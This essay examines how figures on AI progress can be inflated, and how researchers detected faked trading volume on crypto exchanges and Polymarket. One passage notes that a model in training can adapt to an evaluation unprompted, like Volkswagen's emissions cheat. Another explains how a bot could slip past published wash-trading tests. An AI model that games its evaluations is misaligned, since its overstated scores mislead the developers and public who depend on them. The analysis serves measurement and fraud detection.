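# Leading indicators of AI progress that the measured parties can inflate

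## What makes an indicator easy to inflate

A leading indicator is a figure that moves before the outcome people use it to predict. Economists watch building permits, for example, because permits rise before construction does. People who follow artificial intelligence watch scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing AI models), the number of people who use a chatbot, the revenue of companies that sell AI models, and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The public gets many of these figures from the companies they describe, and those companies usually gain when the figures are high.

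An indicator is inflated when there is any gap between the reported figure and what readers take it to measure, whether or not anyone lied. A company that counts generously and explains its method in a footnote has still inflated its figure if most readers miss the footnote. We can show that a company could inflate a number by looking at how it produces the number, but showing that it did requires evidence about the particular case.

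### Who relies on these figures

Forecasters use these indicators directly. The AI Futures Project, which publishes dated predictions about advanced AI, tries to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading developer would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its model originally relied on time horizons measured by METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists newer METR data among the reasons one of its forecasters moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two more inputs, the speed-up that programmers at AI companies get from AI and the annualized revenue of the leading developer. All three methods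 gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three outside measurements would be, because the revenue figures and much of the evidence on speed-up come from the companies themselves.

*The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* (Otto, 2026) describes an index that adds up the AI-related revenues of listed US technology companies, and suggests that investors use it to find investment ideas and check their portfolios' exposure to AI. For companies that do not publish audited accounts, investors often make do with user counts and run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year.

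Regulators need figures to decide whom a rule covers. Some AI laws set thresholds in training compute or annual revenue, and the European Union's Digital Services Act uses the number of users. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under that act on August 31, 2026. The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers data.

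### Five routes of inflation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that patterns in past statistics tend to break down once someone uses them "for control purposes". The better-known version of Goodhart's law, which is later and shorter, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law doesn't cover how the measure goes bad, which for reported figures happens in five main ways.

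*Fabricating units* is the crudest method. A seller on a shopping site pays for five-star reviews from strangers who never bought anything, and they are counted as happy customers. *Counting the same unit twice* can happen by accident, as when a museum's turnstile counts a visitor again after lunch. A tutor *publishes only the best results* by advertising the ten pupils who got into university and leaving out the thirty who did not. An airline *chooses a generous definition* when it counts a flight that lands fourteen minutes late as on time.

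A famous example of *tuning to the test* is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts the case and adds that a model in training can adapt to an evaluation without being told to, whereas Volkswagen needed engineers to study the test and design the cheat. So a developer may unknowingly publish a score that overstates what its model can do.

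Of the ways a figure can come out too high, only fabrication requires a deliberate falsehood, so a search for liars will miss most of them.

### A simple model

Suppose a company's true value on some indicator is θ. It reports θ + f, where f is the inflation. Each unit of f brings a benefit b, in investment or attention, say. Inflating also costs something: money, staff time, the risk of exposure. Let the cost be kf²/2, so that the first faked unit is almost free and each further one costs more than the last. The company's net gain is then bf − kf²/2. It keeps inflating until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which is where kf = b, and so it chooses

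f = b/k.

In this model, the amount of inflation does not depend on the true value θ, so a strong company inflates as much as a weak one if both face the same benefit and cost.

Suppose two companies have true values of 100 and 90, and b is 10 and k is 1 for both. Each adds b/k, or 10, so they report 110 and 100. This kind of inflation does little harm, because the reports preserve the companies' order and the gap between them, and a reader who knows b/k can subtract it to recover both true values.

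But the weaker company may have a lower cost of inflating, say k = 0.4, because nobody audits it or it has less reputation to lose. It then adds 25 and reports 115, ahead of the better company's 110. A reader who sees only the two reports cannot tell whether 115 comes from a high θ or a low k. The same problem arises if the costs are equal but one company has more to gain.

This is a simplified version of a model by the economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) in *Muddled Information*. They call the true value the "natural action" and the ease of inflating "gaming ability". They show that as the incentive to report high grows, the report carries more information about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the example above, if b doubles to 20, the better company adds 20 and the weaker one 50, so the weaker company's undeserved lead grows from 5 to 20. Frankel and Kartik also found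 that showing the figure to a new audience can make it less informative for the existing one. A benchmark that served researchers well could become less useful to them once investors start to trade on it.

The benefit b depends partly on readers, since a company gains little from inflating a number nobody reacts to. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a companion paper by Frankel and Kartik (2019), works out how a decision-maker should take this into account. They use the same quadratic form for the cost of inflation and confirm that reports would fully reveal the true values if everyone had equal gaming ability. In their worked example, true values and gaming abilities vary independently and by the same amount. If decisions follow the report one for one, their formulas imply that only half the variation in reports reflects real differences. A decision-maker who keeps adjusting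 to the data ends up giving the report a weight of 0.68. One who can commit in advance does better with a weight of 0.59, because the weaker response reduces the incentive to inflate and so makes the reports more informative. A regulator might be able to make such a commitment, but competing investors probably cannot, since each would profit by using the number a little more than the others do.

Some evidence suggests that the simple model does not apply to every indicator. *Stakes and Signals*, a study of Brazilian school-leavers, compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. With high stakes, the gap between rich and poor students widened, as one would expect if richer families paid for test preparation. Yet the scores became better at predicting how students did in college,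 whereas the simple model suggests they would become worse. Frankel and Kartik assume that manipulation produces nothing of value, and they note that their result can reverse when the decision-maker cares about the ability to game. Preparing for an exam may teach a student something, and training an AI model hard on the skills a benchmark covers may likewise improve the model. It is hard to see how inventing users could have a similar benefit.

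### Why trends are exposed too

The growth rate of an inflated indicator is accurate only if the fake share of the total stays constant.

Suppose the true value of an indicator rises 10% in a year, from 100 to 110. If the first year's reported figure is accurate but half of the second year's is fake, the reported figure rises from 100 to 220, or 120%. If half were fake in both years, it would rise from 200 to 220. Both figures would be twice the true value, but the growth rate would still be 10%.

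| True value | Fake share of the report | Report | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 110 | 0% → 50% | 100 → 220 | 120% |
| 100 → 110 | 50% → 50% | 200 → 220 | 10% |
| 100 → 200 | 50% → 0% | 200 → 200 | 0% |

If the fake share goes from s₁ to s₂, reported growth (as a multiple) equals true growth times (1 − s₁)/(1 − s₂). The last row of the table shows the unfair case, in which a company that doubles its real business while removing its fakes appears not to have grown. Reported growth matches true growth only if the fake share stays constant. Adding the same number of fakes each year makes growth look slower. For example, 50 fake units in both years would turn 100 and 110 into 150 and 160, reducing reported growth from 10% to about 7%.

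Forecasters do rely on this assumption. To estimate how much AI is speeding up programmers, the AI Futures Project used surveys of employees at the AI developer Anthropic. It conceded that the employees probably overestimate the speedup, but argued that the steep trend survives "unless the bias has been significantly increasing over time". That reasoning is sound, but the simple model gives some reason to worry that the bias has grown. In the model, inflation rises with the stakes (b), and the money and attention that depend on AI figures have been growing quickly. If the stakes grow faster than the true quantity, the inflated share of the figure should grow too, unless better checks have made inflation harder.

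### When the incentive points down

A high figure can subject a company to stricter rules. The strictest tier of the Digital Services Act starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and companies report their own numbers. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the other figures from the same round of designations: 57.2 million for the forum Reddit and 46.6 million for the games platform Roblox.

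A company near such a threshold benefits from reporting fewer users, but only if its count falls below 45 million. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would have had to leave out more than 114 million people to get under it. Roblox would have had to leave out about 1.6 million, or 3.4% of its count, which a slightly narrower definition of a user might achieve. It still reported a number above the threshold, so any choices it made in counting did not spare it the extra duties. A cluster of companies reporting just under the threshold would be the telltale sign of deliberate undercounting.

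An indicator is easier to inflate when a company can choose how to define it. The 159.1 million figure covers only users of ChatGPT's search function, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine call "only a slice" of a larger total. A company can therefore give investors a large number and a regulator a smaller one in the same month, and both can be accurate. When the definitions match, two reports made under opposite incentives are useful to an outsider, because the truth probably lies between them.

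### Four questions to put to any figure

The model needs b and k, and nobody publishes those. Four questions get at them indirectly.

1. Who holds the raw record?
2. What does one more faked unit cost?
3. Can the reporter choose which results appear?
4. Which independent record should move with the true quantity?

If the company alone holds the raw records, outsiders can't check the count, and they would learn of any inflation only through a leak or a court case. The cost of faking one more unit also varies. An extra free account costs almost nothing, but to fake a paying customer, the company has to send real money out and take it back as payment, losing some to fees and perhaps tax.

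An indicator is easy to inflate when the measured party chooses which results to report, even if every result is honest. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major AI developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. These figures show how much room developers have to choose, but not that they dropped bad scores, since a developer may pick an unusual benchmark because its product does something unusual.

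An independent record is evidence outside the reporting party's control that should rise and fall with the true quantity. A restaurant with twice as many customers has to buy more food, so if it claims to have doubled its customers while its suppliers' deliveries stay flat, the claim needs explaining. Such a record seldom gives the exact value, but it makes large inflation harder because the reporting party would have to fake that record too.

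### Why crypto is a useful comparison

Data from markets for crypto-assets, or coins, can help answer these questions. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, and many computers hold identical copies of it. Anyone can read every transaction on a public blockchain, and the activity it records is called "on-chain". The parties appear as wallets, which are accounts with no names attached, and one person can open any number of them. This makes wash trading easy. A wash trader buys and sells with himself or a partner, which raises the recorded volume without his taking a real position. Two wallets that pass a coin back and forth a thousand times look like a busy market to a casual observer.

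Crypto exchanges have a strong incentive to fake trading volume, since traders prefer busy markets and high volume attracts customers and investors. Their records are also unusually open. Even exchanges that match trades on their own computers, off the blockchain, commonly publish the size and price of each trade. Researchers have therefore developed methods for detecting fake activity and tested them, sometimes on cases where other evidence had already shown whether the activity was fake. AI companies seldom release such detailed data about their users or sales, so these methods will carry over only where outsiders can get comparable records.

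## Faked trading volume on crypto exchanges and the tests that exposed it

Crypto exchanges earn a fee on each trade, so they need customers, and in 2019 many customers found an exchange through a ranking site. The best known, CoinMarketCap, sorted exchanges by the trading volume they reported. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of −0.995 between daily rank and volume across more than 260 exchanges, negative because the exchange with the largest volume gets the lowest rank number. CoinMarketCap also referred more web visitors than any other site to 20 of the 26 unregulated exchanges they studied in detail.

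An exchange could therefore climb the list by trading with itself or by encouraging its customers to do so. One exchange, Fcoin, openly gave customers more of its own coins the more they traded. Cong and colleagues estimate in their introduction that an exchange with 70% fake volume ranked 46 places higher than its real volume would have put it. But where they present the calculation, they put the gain at "more than 25" places, which could still take an obscure exchange from 40th to 15th.

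### The claim that 95% was fake

The best-known estimate of faked volume came from Bitwise Asset Management, which had an interest in the result because it wanted permission from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to launch a bitcoin fund. In March 2019 it gave the SEC a study of 81 exchanges, 71 of which it judged to be reporting fake or wash-traded volume. According to ThinkAdvisor's *95% of Spot Bitcoin Trading Volume Is Fake* (2019), the exchanges together reported about $6 billion of bitcoin trading a day, and Bitwise estimated that only about $270 million of it, or 4.5%, was real.

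Bitwise's study used four days of data, according to The Block's *Bitwise* (2019). Bitwise collected the data with a program that read trades off the exchanges' web pages, then looked for oddities such as wide gaps between buying and selling prices. In an earlier draft of *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) object that this method misses some orders and that Bitwise ran no formal statistical tests. Several exchanges denied the accusation that they had faked trading volume.

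In *File No. SR-NYSEArca-2019-01*, a letter to the SEC, a member of the public pointed out another weakness (Blake, 2019). Bitwise treated 71 exchanges as entirely fake and ten as entirely real. If some of the 71 had real customers, as seems likely, the 95% figure is too high. Any faking on the other ten would have the opposite effect, but they accounted for so little of the reported volume that this effect must have been small.

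### Three tests of trade sizes

Cong and colleagues wanted a method that relied less on judgment. They obtained records of about 448 million trades in four major coins (bitcoin, ether, litecoin and XRP) on 29 exchanges between July 9 and November 3, 2019. Each record gave the time, price and size of a trade, but not who made it.

The comparison group was the three exchanges (Coinbase, Bitstamp and Gemini) licensed by New York State's financial regulator, which requires detailed records of every transaction and can punish manipulation. The authors split the other 26 by web traffic into 10 better-known and 16 lesser-known exchanges. The comparison group is small and does not have a clean record. According to the 2021 draft, Coinbase had to pay a fine over wash trading from several years earlier.

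The first test uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of cases, 2 in 17.6%, and so on down to 9 in 4.6%. The pattern arises in quantities that grow by multiplication. Something that grows by a steady percentage has to double to get from 1 to 2 but needs to grow only 11% to get from 9 to 10, so it spends much more time with 1 as its first digit. The sizes of genuine trades should fit this pattern because they range from a few dollars to millions and depend on things that multiply together, such as a trader's wealth and the fraction of it he is willing to risk.

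Benford's law predicts that about 30% of trade sizes will begin with 1, but if a bot picks sizes evenly between 0.1 and 1 bitcoin, each first digit turns up about 11% of the time. On Coinbase, 32.75% of bitcoin trades began with 1, close to the predicted share, and all three regulated exchanges passed in every coin. Two of the 10 better-known unregulated exchanges and eight of the 16 lesser-known ones failed in at least one coin. In a sample this large, a standard test would flag even trivial departures from the law. The test therefore used the digits' percentages instead of raw counts, which made it less sensitive.

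The second test relies on people's preference for round numbers. Someone buying bitcoin by hand is more likely to ask for 0.02 than for 0.0187. Cong and colleagues compared the number of trades at each round size with the number at the most common unrounded size nearby. On Bitstamp, 16.42% of the trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, while the next most common size in that range accounted for 2.54%. A bot that draws sizes at random does not favor 0.02, so the peak there almost disappears when such bots make most of the trades. Half of the lesser-known exchanges showed no peaks at round sizes in any coin.

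The third test concerns the largest trades. In stock markets, the share of trades larger than some size x falls roughly as a power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α), with α between 1 and 2.

The exponent α measures how quickly trades become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1.5, trades above 10 bitcoins are about 32 times rarer than trades above 1 bitcoin. One explanation for this pattern is that investment funds vary enormously in size and each trades as much as it can without moving the price against itself. Wash traders tend to keep each order small to avoid attention, so faked volume should contain too few very large trades. On the exchange Mxc, the estimated α for bitcoin was above 7, which would make trades ten times as large more than ten million times rarer. For every coin tested, α was between 1 and 2 on all the regulated exchanges, half of the better-known unregulated ones, and only three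 of the 16 lesser-known exchanges.

The regulated exchanges passed all three tests, while the better-known unregulated exchanges failed them more than 20% of the time and the lesser-known ones more than 60%. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for such a large difference, though the tests cannot show that any particular trade was fake.

### From odd patterns to a fake share

Cong and colleagues also used rounding to estimate how much of the volume was fake. They divided each exchange's volume into round trades (for bitcoin, multiples of 0.01) and unrounded trades. They then used the regulated exchanges to work out how much unrounded volume normally goes with a given amount of round volume, and counted any unrounded volume beyond that as fake.

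Suppose honest exchanges have 2 units of unrounded volume for each unit of round volume, and another exchange reports 10 round units and 90 unrounded. Its 10 round units justify 20 unrounded ones. The other 70 are excess, and since the exchange reported 100 units in total, its estimated fake share is 70%. In general, with R round units, U unrounded units and an honest ratio r,

fake share = (U − rR)/(U + R),

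or zero if U is less than rR. The authors' actual calculation is a regression on the logarithms of weekly volumes, but the idea is the same. A ratio of 2 is also fairly realistic, since about 30% of trades on the regulated exchanges were round.

The estimated fake share depends heavily on r. If this exchange's honest customers used more trading software and their true ratio was 4, the estimate would fall to 50%. At a ratio of 9, it would be zero.

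By this method, an average of 71% of the volume on unregulated exchanges was fake, with averages of 53% on the better-known exchanges and 82% on the lesser-known ones. Weighting exchanges by volume raises the overall figure to 77.5%. Adjusting for each exchange's age, rank and web traffic lowers the simple average to 61%, and changes the estimates for individual exchanges much more.

| Exchange | Fake share, basic estimate | Fake share, adjusted estimate |
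|---|---|---|
| Binance | 51.8% | 46.5% |
| Bitfinex | 1.9% | 31.3% |
| Bittrex | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| Lbank | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Average, unregulated exchanges | 70.9% | 61.0% |

The paper's statistical errors for these four exchanges are at most about two percentage points, but the figures for Bitfinex and Bittrex each moved by about 30 points. The errors account for chance variation in the data, but not for the possibility that three regulated exchanges are a poor guide to what is normal elsewhere. The adjustment does not solve this problem, because the authors had to estimate it from the same three exchanges. A figure in this table is therefore too weak a basis for accusing a particular exchange.

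Unregulated exchanges more than five years old averaged 48% fake volume, compared with 81% for younger ones. This general pattern fits the simple model of volume inflation, since a new exchange has less reputation to lose.

#### The objection about trading software

Many honest traders also use software. A program that buys on one exchange and sells on another for a small profit may well trade an unrounded amount such as 0.0187 bitcoin. If such programs were more common on unregulated exchanges than on regulated ones, the rounding method would count much of their trading as fake.

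Cong and colleagues reply that trading programs work in much the same way on every exchange, but their source is Alameda Research, a trading firm affiliated with the exchange FTX, which later collapsed in a fraud. They also note that traders did not leave Coinbase when it got its New York licence in 2017. If some kinds of trader avoided regulated exchanges, one might expect them to have left.

Their best reply is a further test, which the 2021 draft describes most fully. Benford's law should hold for trades by honest software as well as by people, so they tested the unrounded trades alone. These trades passed on all the regulated exchanges, but on half of the lesser-known unregulated ones they failed for at least one coin, which honest software would not explain. The power-law test gave a similar result.

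This reply shows that some of the unrounded volume was fake, but not how much. The draft also estimates the fake share from Benford's law alone. For each digit in turn, it assumes that all trades beginning with that digit were real, uses Benford's law to calculate what the total volume should be, and compares that with the reported total. It then takes the median of the nine results. The estimated fake share averaged 16.3% for unregulated exchanges and 3.1% for regulated ones. The draft treats 16.3% as a minimum, because this method misses fake trades whose first digits roughly follow Benford's law. It also acknowledges that the rounding estimate is more of an upper bound if honest software accounts for part of the excess.

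The same authors, using the same data, estimated the share of fake volume on the same exchanges at both 16% and 71%. Both estimates are far above zero, and the evidence that many unregulated exchanges had a lot of fake volume is strong. The 70% figure in the paper's abstract, which people usually quote, is much less certain.

### Checking the tests against leaked records

For most exchanges, the evidence of faking is statistical, but a few have admitted to it. The Canadian exchange Coinsquare, which was not among the 29, admitted in a 2020 settlement with Ontario's securities regulator that about 840,000 wash trades had taken place on its platform. Such admissions don't identify the individual fake trades, though, and researchers need that information to check whether the tests work.

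Mt. Gox, based in Japan, was the largest bitcoin exchange of its day until it collapsed in February 2014. Hackers then leaked its internal records, which included the buyer's and seller's account numbers for every trade. In *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, Aloosh and Li (2023) found 115,275 trades between June 2011 and May 2013 in which the two numbers were the same. These trades, made by 2,887 accounts, were 2.1% of all trades in the period and accounted for 1.4% of the bitcoins traded. *Self-dealing has a long history on crypto exchanges* (Iyob, 2024), an article about the paper's published version, also gives the 2.1% figure.

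The paper also reports that 32.5% of volume came from trading among the 2,887 accounts that traded with themselves at least once. This is not the fake share, because it includes the accounts' trades with each other, which Aloosh and Li say were not necessarily wash trades. A typical account in the group made only about 1% of its trades with itself.

The 2.1% is a minimum, since anyone could open several accounts and trade between them. Some of the self-trades may have been accidents, in which a badly written program bought from itself, but even those inflated the volume.

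Aloosh and Li then applied the tests to the self-trades and to all other trades separately. A good test should flag only the self-trades. Two of the tests came from Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti. One measures how far the volume in ten-minute intervals departs from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. The other counts sudden shifts in the level of trading.

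| Test | Self-trades | All other trades | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law (a score above 15.5 is a fail) | 69.7 | 7.9 | Yes |
| Round sizes (comparisons with a clear peak) | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 | Yes, after changes |
| Power law (α should be between 1 and 2) | 1.58 to 1.88 | 2.05 to 2.67 | No, reversed |
| Distance from log-normal volume | 0.14 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Sudden shifts per month | 7.3 | 0 | Yes |

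Benford's law did best because it worked without adjustment. The rounding test failed at first. Aloosh and Li used the same definition of a round number as Cong and colleagues and found no peaks in either group. The price of bitcoin had ranged from about $1 to $400 during the period, so round sizes were quite different for large and small trades. The test worked once they sorted trades by size and defined round numbers separately for each size range. That correction is sensible, but they made it knowing which trades were fake, which a researcher studying an ordinary exchange would not know.

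The power-law test gave the wrong answer. The self-trades had an α within the range that Cong and colleagues expect of honest trades, while the other trades fell outside it. Cong and colleagues reply that this one failure does not invalidate the test, because early wash trading consisted of many small trades and bitcoin's price was very volatile. They may be right, but the defense is weak because they expected wash traders to make many small trades in 2019 too. Dropping the test would still leave evidence against the unregulated exchanges, since 15 of the 16 lesser-known ones also lacked peaks at round sizes in at least one coin.

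Aloosh and Li compared self-trades with other trades after separating the two groups, but on a real exchange the trades are mixed together. At Mt. Gox, self-trades were only 2% of the total, too few to change the overall pattern of first digits much, so an outsider who ran the Benford test on all the trades would probably have found nothing. The check supports using rounding to detect fakes, but it does not confirm that the excess of unrounded trades gives the right fake share.

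The gap between 2% at Mt. Gox and 70% in 2019 comes partly from Aloosh and Li's narrow definition. The rest may be a real difference, because Mt. Gox had almost no competitors for much of the period and so had no ranking in which to move up. By 2019 hundreds of exchanges were competing for customers, and high volume also attracted people who would pay an exchange to list their new coins.

### What happened once the tests were public

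Cong and colleagues first circulated their paper in late 2019. Since then, two large ranking sites, CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko, have replaced rankings based purely on volume with more complicated formulas. Cong and colleagues write that at least one ranking site made its change in response to their findings. The new formulas reduced the benefit of faking volume (b in the simple model), which may have done more good than catching individual exchanges.

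The tests probably became less useful once they were published, since fakers could read the paper too. "Crypto Wash Trading" acknowledges that some exchanges may have built Benford's law into their wash trading, but says it would be difficult to fake trades that pass all three tests at once. This seems too optimistic, because Coinbase publishes the size of every trade, and a bot that copied those sizes would reproduce the first digits, the round numbers and the large trades together. It would also defeat the estimate of the fake share. Suppose an exchange has 10 units of real volume in round trades and 20 in unrounded ones, and its bot adds another 20 round and 40 unrounded. Two thirds of the volume is now fake, but the ratio of unrounded to round volume is still 2, so the estimate is zero.

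Later results are therefore harder to interpret. Quantpedia's *Detecting Wash Trading in Major Crypto Exchanges* summarizes a study by Sila and colleagues, who applied the rounding and Benford methods to trades from November 2020 to January 2022. The two measures behaved differently, and estimated fake volume rose when prices were volatile, whereas Cong and colleagues had found less faking after volatile weeks. Wash traders may have changed their habits, or the rounding method may be counting legitimate automated trades as fake, and those could well increase when prices are volatile. Li, one of the two researchers who studied Mt. Gox, told Iyob that failing to find wash trading in today's markets would not prove there was none.

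### The four questions for exchange volume

The exchange holds the raw record of trades and keeps the traders' identities to itself. Li thinks that "probably only the exchange will know" how much of its volume is fake, unless a regulator can demand the records. But when trades are made on-chain, outsiders can look for suspicious networks of wallets, as Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) do in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*.

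The cost of faking more volume depends on who is faking it. Mt. Gox typically charged 0.6% to each side of a trade, so a customer who sold himself $1,000 of bitcoin would have lost about $12. An exchange that trades with itself pays the fee to itself, so its extra volume is almost free.

Selective reporting matters less for trading volume than for most indicators. The ranking sites used an exchange's total volume, so leaving out trades would only have lowered it.

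Web traffic is an independent check on reported trading volume, because an exchange with more customers should have more visitors. Lbank reported $52.7 billion of trading in the four coins during the study, more than any of the other 28 exchanges and about three and a half times as much as Coinbase. Yet SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, put Lbank at 92,000 visits a month and Coinbase at 20.7 million. This mismatch is useful evidence because Lbank had passed both the Benford and power-law tests in the two coins for which the study had data.

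Web traffic is also an imperfect test. When another group of analysts used it to accuse the exchange OKEx of faking trading volume, OKEx objected that the comparison was unfair. Professional traders can connect their software directly to an exchange and never visit its website. Traffic estimates can also disagree. Alexa, a rival of SimilarWeb, ranked Lbank 6,422nd among all websites, just behind Bittrex at 5,960th, but SimilarWeb estimated that Bittrex had about 3 million visits a month, more than 30 times as many as Lbank.

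## Circular trading between wallets on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. It settles every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can see which wallets traded with each other and do not have to infer fake trading from trade sizes.

If a share costs 30 cents, traders collectively give the event about a 30% chance. Readers tend to trust that figure more when many people have traded. In January 2026, Dow Jones announced that it would display Polymarket's odds in its publications, including The Wall Street Journal (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*).

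### Why faking was cheap

Polymarket did not check its users' identities, so one person could open thousands of wallets. It also charged no trading fees when Sirolly and colleagues published their study in November 2025. A user could therefore trade between their own wallets at a steady price at no cost.

Many users also had a reason to do so. Crypto companies often launch a new coin by giving some of it to people who were already active on their service, and traders had speculated about a Polymarket coin since 2024. The company confirmed in October 2025 that it planned such a giveaway. Anyone who expected the giveaway to reward trading volume had an incentive to inflate their own. In the simple model, the hope of free coins raised the benefit b, while free trading and unlimited wallets kept the cost k close to zero.

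Polymarket's way of counting volume made it even cheaper to fake. Each share traded adds $1 to the published volume, even if it costs only a tenth of a cent. A trader could buy 100,000 such shares for $100 and add $100,000 to the volume each time he passed them from one of his wallets to another.

Counting each share as $1 of volume overstates the money traded even when every trade is genuine. *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning* (Schwartz, 2024) reported that the research firm Inca Digital found about $1.75 billion of actual transactions in the presidential market, where Polymarket showed $2.7 billion. Over the platform's history up to October 2025, users traded 29.0 billion shares for $15.5 billion, so this definition alone nearly doubled the reported volume.

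### Why simpler methods fail

One way to find wash trading is to look for closed loops of trades. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, did this for IDEX and EtherDelta, two exchanges that recorded their trades on a blockchain. They first looked for groups of accounts linked by circular trading and kept those that appeared at least 100 times. Within each group, they searched for sets of trades that left every account with what it had at the start, to within 1% of the average trade. They found $159 million of wash trading, which made up 4% of all trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta, and described this as a lower bound.

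Loops on Polymarket often fail to close. Suppose wallet A sells 100 shares to B, B sells them to C, and C plans to sell them back to A. If a stranger's order arrives first, the stranger gets the shares instead. The loop stays open and A's position has changed, so the method finds nothing, even though two of the three trades were fake. Some wash traders start by buying from strangers and finish by selling to them. In a market on US job growth, 16 wallets passed the same 95 shares along a chain of 985 trades before selling them back to the market. Other groups trade in a loop only once, so a rule that requires 100 repetitions would miss them.

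Another approach is to flag wallets that buy and sell quickly while holding very little, but this would also flag lawful market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Sirolly and colleagues cite an earlier study of the 2012 US presidential election market on Intrade, where two of the largest traders closed more than half of their positions within the same second. Those traders were exploiting price differences, which is legal.

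### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

Sirolly and colleagues built their method on the difference between market makers, who trade with anyone, and wash traders, who want to trade with their own wallets.

Each wallet i gets a starting score, x⁰ᵢ, for its habit of closing positions. A wallet closes a position when it disposes of at least 99.5% of its largest holding in that market since it last closed one. The starting score is the fraction of the wallet's trading that took place in markets where it closed at least one position. A wallet that did 70% of its trading in such markets starts at 0.7, and one that always holds until the event is decided starts at 0.

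The next step brings in the wallet's partners. If bᵢⱼ is the fraction of wallet i's volume that it traded with wallet j, the new score is

xᵢ ← ½(x⁰ᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ).

A wallet's updated score is the average of its starting score and its partners' current scores, with each partner weighted by volume. Since the partners' scores change too, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Each round at least halves the largest remaining error, and the scores for the Polymarket data settled after only 12 rounds.

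Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other both start with a score of 1 and stay there, since ½(1 + 1) = 1. A market maker who always closes his positions also starts at 1, but if his partners have scores of 0.1, his score falls to ½(1 + 0.1) = 0.55.

Interruptions have little effect on this method. If strangers with scores of 0.1 intercept 5% of each colluding wallet's trading, the two wallets' common score x satisfies x = ½(1 + 0.95x + 0.05 × 0.1), which gives about 0.96.

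Finally, the algorithm flags a trade if both wallets score at or above a threshold. For each market, it chooses the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separates the flagged wallets from everyone else, based on the share of the flagged wallets' volume that was traded with outsiders. If that share exceeds 10% at every possible threshold, the algorithm flags nothing in that market.

The scores use a wallet's trades across the whole platform, which helps protect innocent users. Two strangers might happen to trade only with each other in one tiny market, but are unlikely to do so in every market they enter.

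### How much volume the method flagged

The algorithm flagged 24.2% of all shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025. About 14% of the 1.26 million wallets did more than half of their trading in flagged trades.

| Period | Flagged share of weekly volume |
|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | Almost none |
| December 2024 | Nearly 60% |
| May 2025 | Under 5% |
| Early October 2025 | About 20% |

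Swings this large make volume growth almost useless as an indicator. If genuine trading had stayed level between December 2024 and May 2025, reported volume would have fallen by about 58%, because (1 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.05) is about 0.42.

The algorithm flagged 45% of the volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in other political markets and 3% in markets on crypto prices and events. Wash traders often chose candidates and teams with almost no chance of winning, whose shares cost very little. For example, the market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election was the fifth-largest in Polymarket's history by number of shares, with 327 million, but traders paid only $2.6 million for them. The algorithm flagged 98.5% of that market's volume.

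Because of this preference for cheap shares, the fraction of the money traded that was fake was probably lower than 24%. The 24% estimate also depends on the settings, and a fixed threshold of 0.99 in every market would have reduced it to 18.0%. Sirolly and colleagues chose two of their settings partly by checking that they gave reasonable results in markets where diagrams of the trading showed suspicious clusters, so the estimate involves some judgment.

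The algorithm flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all on the 2024 presidential election and its aftermath. Schwartz had reported that another research firm, Chaos Labs, attributed about a third of the volume in the presidential market to wash trading. Chaos Labs compared wallets' purchases with their sales and their holdings with their volume, after trying to remove market makers. The true figure for those markets remains unknown, because Chaos Labs may still have counted some honest traders, and the algorithm from Sirolly and colleagues also gives zero when it cannot cleanly separate wash traders from honest ones.

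### The "MAY" wallets and other checks

It is hard to find an innocent explanation for some of the flagged wallets. Two hundred of them had display names that began with "MAY". Two of these, MAY175 and MAY176, traded the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. In under four weeks, the 200 wallets traded 116.5 million shares worth $113 million, with 99.8% of that volume inside the group, and lost a combined $57.86.

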